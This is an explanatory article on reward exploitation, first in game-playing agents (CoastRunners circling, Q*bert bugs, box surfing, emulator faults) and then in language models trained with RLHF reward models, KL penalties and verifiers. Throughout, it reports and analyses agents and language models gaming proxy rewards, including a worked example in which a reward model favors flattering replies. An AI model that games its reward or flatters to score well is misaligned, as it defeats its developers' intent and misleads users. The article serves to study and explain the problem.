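# Reward exploitation in game-playing agents and in language models trained on learned rewards

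## How game agents and language models are rewarded

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, a procedure scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-reward actions more likely. Engineers used this method to build programs that beat the best human Go players, and they now use it in the last stages of training chatbots. In both settings, systems have sometimes increased their reward without doing what their designers wanted. Researchers call this reward exploitation, reward hacking or specification gaming.

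Go programs and chatbots get their rewards from very different sources. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was rewarded only for the result of a game. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) set the reward to zero for every move until the game ended, then to +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The rules of Go determine who won, so nobody had to judge whether any single move was good.

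There is no rule for deciding whether a chatbot has given good advice. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to rank alternative replies to the same request, trained a second neural network to predict which reply the contractors would prefer, and used its output as InstructGPT's reward. This reward could be wrong because it was a prediction of people's preferences, whereas AlphaGo's was the result of a finished game.

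### Imitate first, optimize second

Both game agents and language models are trained as policies, which are rules that give each possible action a probability. AlphaGo's policy network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for every legal move. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) explains how a language model is also a policy. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. In InstructGPT's training, each complete reply counted as one attempt and received one reward from the preference network at the end.

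AlphaGo and InstructGPT also share a training method. It begins with imitation learning, which makes the policy more likely to do what people did in the same situation. AlphaGo's designers used 30 million positions from games on an online Go server, about 160,000 games according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). The trained network picked the human expert's move in 57% of positions it had not seen before. But predicting expert moves is a different task from winning, so the designers trained a copy of the network by reinforcement learning, in games against earlier versions of itself. This made moves from won games more probable and moves from lost games less probable. Silver and colleagues described this stage as adjusting the policy "towards the correct goal of winning games". The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original, which had the same structure.

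Although the second stage produced a stronger policy, the imitation policy worked better inside AlphaGo's search procedure, which looks ahead through many possible continuations. The designers guessed that this was because people choose among a diverse set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Language models can similarly narrow their range of outputs, and the penalty described below is partly meant to prevent this.

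The InstructGPT team started with GPT-3, a model that had learned to predict the next token of internet text. Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The team then trained the preference network on rankings of replies to another 33,000 prompts. Finally, it optimized the policy against that network on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The team's main measure of success was contractors' preference, and contractors preferred replies from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to replies from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This procedure, training a policy against a model of human preference, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

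Some systems skip the stage of imitating humans. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, saw no human games, and won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). Its successor AlphaZero learned chess and shogi the same way, with each finished game scored by the rules as −1, 0 or +1 (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning*). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained without the demonstration stage, although it still began from a network that had learned to predict human text.

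None of these systems took its reward from a model of human preference, and this is probably not a coincidence. The rules of Go determine who wins however unusual the play is, so AlphaGo Zero's reward remained accurate even when its play was unlike any human's. A reward model trained on people's comparisons of ordinary replies may not be accurate on unusual ones.

### What computes the reward

Much confusion about reward exploitation starts with the word "reward", which can refer to several things. The true objective is what the designers want the system to do, whether or not anything measures it. A proxy reward is any reward that stands in for that objective. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term in its title as behavior that meets the literal specification "without achieving the intended outcome", which assumes that the specification and the intended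 outcome can differ. The table compares the true objective with the three sources of reward relevant here.

| | What computes it | From what | Does it change during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True objective | Usually nothing; people estimate it by inspection and testing | The designers' intentions | No, unless the designers change their minds |
| Game reward | The game's own program | The final result or the running score | No |
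| Reward model | A neural network | The prompt and the reply, using weights that training fitted to human comparisons | Only if developers retrain it |
| Verifier | A checking program | The answer, plus a stored solution or a set of tests | Usually not |

In Go, the game reward matches the true objective because the designers wanted a program that wins. In many video games, however, an agent can collect points along the way without doing what its designers intended. Designers also add shaped rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning, and each one is another chance for the proxy reward to diverge from the true objective. Apart from problems with the scoring formula, the simulator may contain a bug that lets the agent earn points by doing something physically impossible.

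A reward model can fail without any bug because it is an estimate fitted to a limited sample of noisy human judgments. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Developers can freeze the reward model while the policy changes, or keep retraining it on new human comparisons of the policy's latest output. Ziegler and colleagues tried both, and with the second method they retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. They did this because a model fitted only to the starting policy's text would end up scoring text of a different kind.

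Game programs also commonly use a value network, which, like a reward model, takes in a situation and outputs a number. The number is a prediction of the game's final result. Unlike a frozen reward model's scores, this prediction is confirmed or corrected when each game ends.

Verifiers fall between a game's rules and a reward model. R1-Zero's training program checked mathematics problems by comparing the final answer with the known one, and programming problems by compiling the code and running it against test cases. DeepSeek's engineers kept learned reward models out of this reasoning training because they had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale runs. They did use reward models for R1 itself, to score general helpfulness and safety. The earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described rule-based checking as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation".

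*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) formally describes how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can reward wrong answers. The verifier returns 1 if it accepts an answer and 0 if it does not, so training maximizes the average probability of acceptance. A wrong answer that passes the check adds as much to that average as a right one. A verifier's safety therefore depends on how many wrong answers it accepts and how easily the policy can find them.

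*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the later training of language models into imitation of example answers, tuning to human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiers. Current chatbots usually go through all three stages, so when a finished chatbot misbehaves, it can take some work to find out which reward was responsible.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

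People find it hard to give a reply a consistent mark out of ten and much easier to say which of two replies is better. The training of a reward model uses only the easier judgment. Take a prompt x, a reply a that the labeler preferred and a reply b that the labeler rejected. If r is the reward model's score, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

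averaged over all the comparisons. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When both replies have the same score, the predicted chance that the labeler prefers a is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. A lead of one point for a raises the chance to 73% and lowers the loss to 0.31. If the rejected reply leads by two points the loss is 2.13, and training moves the scores hard in the other direction. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied this loss to pairs of summaries. Ouyang and colleagues showed each labeler between four and nine replies at once and used every pair in the ranking, so that nine replies gave 36 comparisons.

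The idea behind the formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, published in 1952. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) adopted it and likened it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. A reward model in effect rates replies in the same way.

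As with Elo, only differences between scores matter. Adding ten points to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. The more serious limitation is that the loss involves only replies that somebody compared. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between outputs of policies from the imitation stage. The network will still score a reply unlike any of those, but no human judgment bears directly on whether that score is sensible.

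### The RLHF objective and the KL penalty

Optimizing a policy against such a network with nothing to hold it back invites trouble, because the training algorithm favors high scores wherever they occur, including where the scores are wrong. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true objective falls. The usual precaution is to charge the policy for moving away from where it started. Write π for the policy under training and ρ for the reference policy, the earlier policy, usually a product of imitation, from which developers measure departure. RLHF then maximizes

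average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, ρ)

where the average runs over prompts x and over replies y that π generates. The number β sets the price of departure. KL(π, ρ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another: the average, over replies drawn from π, of the logarithm of π's probability for the reply divided by ρ's. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The penalty term as a whole is a KL anchor.

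Suppose only two replies are possible, and the reference policy gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time. The reward model scores the plain answer 1 and the flattering one 2. If training makes the two replies equally likely, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats. If the policy always flatters, the divergence is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats.

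| Share of flattering replies | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) | Total at β = 0.5 | Total at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (reference policy) | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.51 | 1.24 | 1.45 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.30 | 0.85 | 1.77 |

At the higher β, the even split scores best of the three policies. At the lower β, flattering every time scores best. A policy that always answered plainly would diverge from the reference policy by only 0.11 nats, because the reference policy already gave plain answers nine times in ten. The penalty is large for making rare replies common and small for making common replies slightly more common, regardless of which reply is better. If the designers wanted plain answers, the penalty slows the shift toward flattery only because the reference policy rarely flattered. It would have slowed that shift much less if the reference policy had flattered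 half the time. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) gives an exact formula for the policy that maximizes the objective: the reference policy's probabilities, reweighted by an exponential of the reward divided by β.

Divergences are larger for real text because the logarithms add up over every token. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 8 nats on continuations of 24 tokens. At that divergence, a typical continuation is about 3,000 times as probable under the trained policy as under the reference policy.

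Developers have used the penalty for several reasons. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that it discourages the policy from collapsing into a single kind of output and keeps the output close to what the reward model was trained on. In Ziegler's experiments on writing style, labelers judged only the style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Ouyang and colleagues added it explicitly to reduce overoptimization. In some recent training, the reference policy itself changes. In the runs that *DeepSeek-R1* describes, β was only 0.001, and the engineers replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps, so the policy could end up much further from where it started than the distance penalized at any one time.

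### From games to language models

In a passage Willison quoted, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in August 2024 that a language model's reward model is "just a vibe check" and that a policy soon learns to game it if training runs too long. To contrast this with game agents, he imagined AlphaGo trained the way chatbots are. In his example, reported by The Decoder, people would compare board positions and pick the ones they liked, and after about 100,000 comparisons a network would imitate their preferences. Karpathy also wrote that nobody had yet convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. Within five months DeepSeek had done it for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, but summaries and advice still have no clear measure of success like winning a game.

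If Karpathy's contrast is right, it is unclear whether anyone should have expected lessons from games to apply to language models. The best-known game cases involved faulty simulators and badly chosen scores, and a reward model has neither. Chatbot training also starts with a model that already imitates people competently and penalizes departures from it, while many game agents started from random play with no such penalty. However, the training algorithms are closely related, and Christiano and colleagues developed their RLHF method on Atari games and simulated robots. They were already concerned that an agent would exploit weaknesses in a learned reward. Krakovna and colleagues, who had collected about 60 cases of reward exploitation by 2020, expected the problem to get worse as algorithms improved, because a stronger optimizer can find loopholes that a weaker one misses.

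There are several kinds of evidence. Case reports of single agents show that something can happen but not how often. Training records show how programs changed over a run. Researchers have also trained opponents to look for weak spots in finished programs. Controlled experiments vary one thing at a time, and some use a gold reward model, a large reward model that stands in for the true objective so that researchers can measure the damage. Mathematical theory covers what a KL anchor can guarantee, and observations of frontier models show what has happened in the systems people use.

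## Reports of agents exploiting emulator and physics bugs

The best-documented cases of agents exploiting simulator bugs come from Atari console games and from a simulated game of hide-and-seek.

### The blinking platforms in Q*bert

In Q*bert the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, dodging enemies, and completes a level by changing the color of every platform. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks to play it and seven other Atari games using an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s. The algorithm started with a network with random weights. In each round it made 798 copies, added random noise to each copy's weights, and ran every copy through one game. It then ranked the copies by score and replaced the network with a weighted average of the best 50. Each copy's share of the average depended only on its rank, so the top copy got about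 8% regardless of how far ahead it was.

The reward was the game's own unadjusted score. One trained agent completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level, but the platforms started to blink and the score rose to nearly a million before the time limit ended the game. Chrabaszcz and colleagues concluded that the agent had discovered a bug but could not say what caused it.

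The agent could not use the bug reliably. When the researchers ran the same network through 30 test games, it scored low in 22 of them. Its weights were identical each time, and it always took the action it rated highest. Only the start of the game differed, because the researchers inserted a random delay of up to 30 idle actions, and this was enough to make the agent fail. The best of their three Q*bert training runs averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, which is about what eight scores near a million and 22 low ones would give. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. The famous score therefore seems to come from one training run in three, and from about a quarter of that run's test games. The agent's behavior looks more like a sequence of moves that happened to work from certain starting positions than a general skill at triggering the bug.

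### Box surfing in hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put two teams of agents, hiders and seekers, in a simulated arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. At each step the hiders received +1 if the seekers could see none of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each game the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. Agents received no reward for touching boxes or ramps.

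After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. Another 75 million games later, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million games after that, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. The researchers expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million games in all, the seekers had learned what the researchers called box surfing, in which they brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed from the ramp onto the box, and rode it across the arena to the shelter.

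It worked because agents moved by applying a force to their own bodies, and the simulation allowed this whether or not they were touching the ground. An agent standing on a box and gripping it could therefore push itself along and take the box with it, which a person standing on a crate cannot do. The hiders eventually learned to lock every box before they built anything. This only partly worked, and their reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

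Box surfing also depended on the rest of the setup. Baker and colleagues compared seven versions of the arena with different amounts of randomness. In all three versions with random walls, agents went through all six stages of strategy, including surfing. In the four versions without walls, agents never got past locking ramps, and in three of those they stopped well before that. The flaw in the movement rules presumably existed in every version, but agents learned to exploit it only after a long series of other discoveries had made it useful.

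Hiders also benefited from such flaws, sometimes running out of the environment while holding boxes as shields. The reward rules included a penalty of 10, ten times the ordinary reward, for going too far outside an 18-meter square. OpenAI, where the team worked, wrote in its announcement that agents "quite often" find an unintended way to exploit the environment or the physics engine.

Whether box surfing counts as reward exploitation depends on what the designers wanted. Baker and colleagues wanted to see competition produce complex behavior, and they counted surfing as the fifth of six strategies that showed it. In their closing discussion, they also listed it among the "small inaccuracies" they hoped future environments would avoid. More generally, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent finding a loophole as a good sign when someone is testing a learning algorithm, because the algorithm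 has found a new way to reach the stated objective, but as a problem when someone needs the intended task done.

### A bug discovered in 2026

Researchers are still finding new cases in old games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a series of rooms, collecting keys and avoiding skulls, and scores so rarely that the game has long been a standard test of exploration. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, searched the game with an algorithm that used no trained player. The algorithm kept a population of saved game states and continued each one for a few steps with almost random actions. When a player died, the algorithm replaced that state with a copy of the highest-scoring surviving state, breaking ties in favor of the least familiar one.

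The search found an undocumented bug. Each level has a middle room with a torch and a rolling skull. If the player jumps left from the right-hand rope and touches the skull's platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the player can repeat the trick forever. Because the algorithm favored high scores, this loop would have kept the whole search on one level. Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a detector that examined the screen whenever the game awarded points, and they treated the unintended reward as a death so that the search discarded it.

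They also had to handle an older exploit in the same game, in which the player stays in a treasure room and repeatedly collects 1,000 points. Their evaluation program discarded any test game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000. A game with 29 would have passed, but the check gave the training algorithm no reward, so the policy was under little pressure to find the gap.

### Emulator faults that worked against the agent

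Some bugs distort the reward without helping any player. Most Atari research uses the Arcade Learning Environment, which emulates the original games and gives the agent each change in score as a reward. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde trained agents on all 61 of its games and found several faults (*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, 2019). Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues found two more while developing Go-Explore, an algorithm that saves promising game states, returns to them and explores from there (*First return, then explore*, 2021).

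| Game | Fault | Consequence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix, Video Pinball, Defender | The emulator returns a reward of −1,000,000 when the score reaches a million and rolls over | Almost perfect play can end with any score between zero and a million | Ignore any reward below −1,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | The same rollover | Agents cannot learn to score above a million | A patch to the environment |
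| Montezuma's Revenge | A player on the last life cannot move to the next level | An agent that gives up lives freely gets stuck | End each game at the first death |
| BattleZone, Yars' Revenge | The game sometimes never ends and gives no more points | One occurrence can spoil a whole training run | End the game after five minutes without reward |

The rollover mostly damaged the measurements. In their first runs on Asterix, Toromanoff and colleagues saw scores climb to a million and then collapse to random values, although the agent was still playing almost perfectly. Like many Atari researchers, they clipped every reward to between −1 and +1 during training, so the agent probably lost no more than one point to the false penalty. But the published scores were misleading, because a weaker agent could easily end up with the higher reported score. Ape-X and Rainbow, two well-known earlier agents,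 show the same erratic pattern on Asterix.

In Go-Explore, the score rollover may have affected the search itself. The best scores recorded in its exploration phase include 999,999 in Video Pinball and 999,998 in Yars' Revenge. This is probably because any game that passed a million was recorded with a million points missing, so the algorithm kept games that ended just below a million. Ecoffet and colleagues patched the rollover in Montezuma's Revenge to compare their agents with the human record of 1.2 million. After the patch, their best version averaged about 1.7 million.

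The last-life bug affected a version of Go-Explore that used a trained policy to return to earlier states. Losing a life carried no penalty, so the policy learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster. It therefore often reached the treasure room at the end of the level with no lives to spare, and the emulator would not let it continue. The original game has no such restriction, so sacrificing lives would have been a sensible shortcut without the emulator bug.

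### Why search finds bugs

Agents in training play far more than any human tester could. In one of their standard runs, Baker and colleagues simulated 132 million games of hide-and-seek in 34 hours, or more than a thousand games a second. Mhammedi and Cohan ran 100 searches of Montezuma's Revenge, each of 400 million frames. At the console's 60 frames per second, the 100 searches add up to about 21 years of continuous play.

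With so many attempts, even rare accidents are likely to happen at least once. Suppose random play triggers a certain bug once in ten million games. A tester who plays a thousand games has about a one in 10,000 chance of seeing it. In 132 million games, it would happen about 13 times.

An exploit found by accident can persist because the training algorithm selects for whatever scored well. In the Q*bert experiment, a copy of the network that stumbled on the blinking platforms would have gone to the top of the ranking, and the next network would have been a little more like it. A human player who saw the platforms blink would probably suspect a glitch and might feel that the points did not count. The algorithm ranked the copies using only their 798 scores, which carried no information about fairness or what the game's designers intended.

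Finding these bugs does not require intelligence. A search using almost random key presses found the Montezuma's Revenge bug. The search did need a way to save progress, so that it could start from the middle room as easily as from the beginning. This is easy in a simulator, but a robot that falls in a real building cannot go back to the moment before the fall.

Some evidence suggests that search will not find every loophole, or even every obvious improvement. In Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine with limited oxygen, most of Chrabaszcz's runs ended with an agent that sank to the bottom, fired left and right, and suffocated. The researchers thought this strategy was so much better than random play, and so easy to reach, that the algorithm could hardly escape from it. The same evolution strategy scored nearly a million points in another game by exploiting a previously unknown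 bug. Search tends to find strategies it can reach through small steps that are rewarded immediately, so it can more easily keep a bug that gives points at once than a better strategy that lowers the score at first.

### Why a patch usually works

In all of these games, researchers could deal with the fault once they knew about it, and the repairs were small: a corrected reward, a time limit, or a test for one room. This is partly because a bug occurs under specific conditions, such as when the player touches a particular platform with a key or the score passes a particular number. A badly chosen score is harder to repair. In the racing game CoastRunners, the points led a boat to drive in circles, and in Q*bert they led another agent to kill itself repeatedly to lure an enemy to its death. In these cases the program works correctly, and someone has to decide what it should have rewarded instead.

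It also helps that the simulator is closed. Its program changes only when the developers change it, and the agent can affect it only through the moves of the game. After a repair, the developers can run the training again and check that the behavior is gone. Krakovna and colleagues note that designers commonly assume an agent cannot alter its own task specification. They accept this assumption for an agent in a sandboxed simulator but not for one acting in the world, where the reward is stored on a computer or in somebody's head and the agent might be able to influence either.

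Patching a simulator fixes only the faults that somebody has noticed. Toromanoff and colleagues discovered the endless games by chance and thought other games probably had the same problem. Researchers had worked on Montezuma's Revenge for years before anyone noticed the middle-room bug. For language models, the more important limitation is that a reward model has no equivalent of the faulty room, and usually no single line of code that an engineer could correct.

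### The wrong-assumption argument

The researchers who discovered these cases drew different conclusions from them. Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw the Q*bert score mainly as a sign that evolution strategies behave differently from other learning algorithms, sometimes exploiting a game and sometimes getting stuck. Baker and colleagues called for research into ways of generating environments without unwanted behaviors.

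Krakovna and colleagues addressed the objection that simulator bugs are amusing but irrelevant because the real world has none. They described a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argued that the underlying problem is "a failure of abstraction" rather than the bug itself. Whoever set the task wrongly assumed that the simulated physics would make walking the way to move forward. Someone who designs a system to manage real traffic might similarly assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes. Designers seldom write such assumptions down, because most of them never occurred to anyone. As tasks become more complex, designers will overlook more of them.

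The traffic system was hypothetical, so in 2020 this was an argument by analogy, but the Atari faults give it some support. The rollover in Montezuma's Revenge did no harm for years because, as Ecoffet and colleagues note, no earlier agent had come near a million points. Similarly, the endless games in BattleZone became a serious problem when Toromanoff and colleagues removed the 30-minute limit that many researchers had put on every game. In both cases the bug was already there, and stronger agents or longer games exposed it. Krakovna and colleagues expected this pattern, predicting that more capable systems would make the problem worse.

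The argument gives a reason to think that designers of any complicated task will make wrong assumptions. It is a weaker guide to how much harm to expect, because we can't infer from it how many of those assumptions an agent will find, or whether exploiting them will yield more reward than doing the task.

### What lists of anecdotes leave out

Many of these reports come from evolutionary computation, the field that also produced the Q*bert agent's training method. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved the bodies and behavior of virtual creatures that competed in a simulated three-dimensional world, and Baker and colleagues place their own experiment in that tradition. In 2018 Joel Lehman and a large group of colleagues published *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes. That same year Victoria Krakovna merged this collection and several others into a public list of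 specification gaming examples, which had 30 entries in April 2018 and around 60 two years later.

A list of 60 exploits, each obvious only in hindsight, makes it less convincing to say that the designers should simply have closed the loophole, as people tend to do when they hear about just one. The list also shows that exploits have happened in many kinds of system and under many kinds of reward.

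Nobody can calculate a rate of exploitation from Krakovna's list, because it does not record how many agents trained without exploiting anything. Volunteers send in cases through a form, and Krakovna keeps those that are clearly hacks and leaves out solutions that are merely poor. People are more likely to remember and report a robot that slides along on its folded legs than an emulator that returns the wrong number. Growth in the list is also hard to interpret, since it could reflect more exploitation, more training or more people who know about the form.

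Dull cases are also easy to lose before anyone can submit them. Much of what we know about the Atari faults comes from appendices and supplements to papers on other subjects. A researcher who quickly fixed a similar fault without writing it up would have left no published record of it.

Some of the original papers include enough data for a rough count. Chrabaszcz and colleagues published final scores for 48 longer training runs, covering eight games and two evolution strategies, and only one run has a score that the Q*bert bug would explain. They reported no exploited bugs in the other games. For the emulator, an error distorted the reward or stopped play in at least six of 61 games, counting Toromanoff's five faulty games and Montezuma's Revenge. This count is a minimum because researchers found most of these faults while trying to measure something else.

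## Reports of high scores that missed the designers' aim

An agent can also follow the rules of a working game, score well and still not do what its designers wanted. A high score therefore doesn't prove that an agent is playing well, although people commonly believe that a game's score is the true objective. That belief does no harm in Go, but many video games award points to entertain people, who already know what the game is about.

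### The boat that never finished the race

The best-known case comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a short OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about an agent trained on the motorboat game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, but none for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and they included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games.

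The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored 20% more on average than human players. Its score was higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally. Circling was therefore a better solution to the problem the agent was given, and a better training algorithm would not have made it race. Clark and Amodei did not report how many agents they trained or how many of them circled.

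They concluded that engineers often find it hard or impossible to specify everything they want from an agent, and so use imperfect measures that are easy to take. This often works well, but when it fails the system is no longer reliable or predictable. They also suggested that the agent could imitate people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could also judge the agent's play, and even a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. An agent trained on many racing games might infer that finishing is usually the point.

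Clark and Amodei also described how the last idea could go wrong. An agent might learn from many games that driving off the road carries a small penalty, then wrongly assume the same in a setting where the penalty should be large. If a neural network supplied the inferred reward, it might give high scores to behavior that served no reasonable goal. The same problem could affect the reward models used in RLHF.

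### Trading lives for points in Q*bert

In the experiments that uncovered the Q*bert scoring bug, Chrabaszcz and colleagues also saw an agent exploit the game without a bug. It collected some points at the start, then stopped working on the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so it could repeat the jump to raise its score without a net loss of lives.

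It is reasonable to award points for killing enemies and extra lives for a high score, so a designer who checked these rules one at a time would find nothing wrong. The trouble comes from a cycle that combines them. In the CoastRunners lagoon, the agent likewise returns to where it was with more points than before.

### Clipped rewards

Many early Atari agents learned from rewards that differed from the game score. DeepMind's deep Q-network, which popularized this line of research, was trained on clipped rewards, in which any gain of points counted as +1 and any loss as −1. Clipping let researchers use the same training settings on games with very different point scales, but it also changed the task. An agent trained this way gets ten times as much reward for hitting ten 10-point targets as for hitting one 100-point target, although the game values them equally. Researchers then evaluated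 the agent by its unclipped score.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues left the rewards unclipped and noticed that their agents concentrated on whatever gave the largest rewards, sometimes neglecting the game's main objective. In Space Invaders, the best agent hit the mother ship every time it crossed the top of the screen. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible and went to the place where enemies appear, to collect points for killing them, but it could not detect when the invincibility ended.

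Clipping rewards would probably have made the Q*bert suicide loop less rewarding, since killing an enemy would have earned no more than recoloring one platform. It would probably have had little effect on the lagoon strategy in CoastRunners, where the agent gained by hitting many targets rather than a few valuable ones. Clipping changes which unwanted strategies earn high rewards, and nobody chose it with the aim of the game in mind.

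### Bonuses that can and cannot create loops

The points in CoastRunners were part of the game, but designers often add similar points themselves. Krakovna and colleagues classify the boat's targets as a shaped reward. Designers use shaped rewards because an agent that starts with random actions may never reach the goal and so have nothing to learn from.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle while riding it to a particular place. When they rewarded the agent for progress toward the goal, it learned to ride in a loop. It received a reward while riding toward the goal and no penalty while riding away, so it could keep collecting rewards forever without arriving.

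A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe to add. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the value of a reward shrinks for each step of delay. An agent that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects a total bonus of

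[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel. The second and third brackets cancel in the same way at s₂, and so on down the line, like the sections of a folding telescope. After T steps only two terms are left:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term disappears if the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an attempt can end. In an endless task with γ below 1, it shrinks toward zero as long as the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The agent cannot change its starting point, so the bonus shifts every policy's total by the same amount, and the policy that was best without the bonus is still best with it.

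In the bicycle example, if the potential is minus the distance to the goal in meters and γ is 1, riding from 100 meters away to 90 meters away earns −90 − (−100) = 10. Riding back earns −100 − (−90) = −10, so the loop earns nothing. A bonus of 1 for each meter ridden toward the goal, with no penalty for riding away, would earn 10 on every loop.

Ng and colleagues also proved that this is the only form of added reward guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the designer knows nothing else about the environment. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to other added rewards, which may make a worse policy look best, though they can be harmless in a particular game. This form would not have fixed CoastRunners, because it preserves the best policy for the original reward, and that game's original reward was already wrong.

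### OpenAI Five's reward table

OpenAI Five, a program that plays Dota 2, was trained with many bonuses that lacked this guarantee and still beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy a building called the ancient in the other team's base. A game lasts about 20,000 of the program's time steps, so the final result gives very little information about which actions helped.

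*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) lists 21 rewards and penalties, including those in the table below. Every amount except the one for winning shrinks by 40% for each ten minutes of play. The last column applies this rule to an event half an hour into the game.

| Event | Reward at the start | Reward after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | 5 |
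| Destroying a barracks | 6 | 1.30 |
| Destroying a third-tier tower | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| Dying | −1 | −0.22 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | −0.13 |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | 0.0013 |
| One second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | −0.03 |

A kill brings a lot of gold and experience, which earn rewards of their own, so the designers subtracted 0.6 for killing an enemy to keep the total from getting too large. They had to set this number with the other rewards in mind.

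Berner and colleagues write that they modeled the rewards loosely on potential-based shaping but that its guarantees do not apply. The guarantees fail for the gold reward because a hero is rewarded for gaining gold but not penalized for spending or losing it, much as the bicycle kept its bonus when it rode away from the goal.

OpenAI Five did not learn to collect bonuses in a loop instead of trying to win, probably in part because its designers made the rewards zero-sum. They subtracted the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's reward, so if both teams spent the game collecting gold without fighting, neither would gain any reward. Competition should also have discouraged either team from looping while the other fought. In training the program mostly played against its current self, and a team that wasted time collecting bonuses would have lost towers and barracks to opponents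 who attacked.

The shrinking amounts also help, because a barracks is nominally worth more than a win only in the first four minutes or so, when hardly anyone could destroy one. The designers added this rule for a different reason. Heroes become so powerful late in the game that they collect far more rewards, and training would otherwise have neglected the early game. It also helps that most of the bonuses are for things good players try to do anyway. The team chose them at the start of the project from its members' knowledge of Dota and later made only minor changes.

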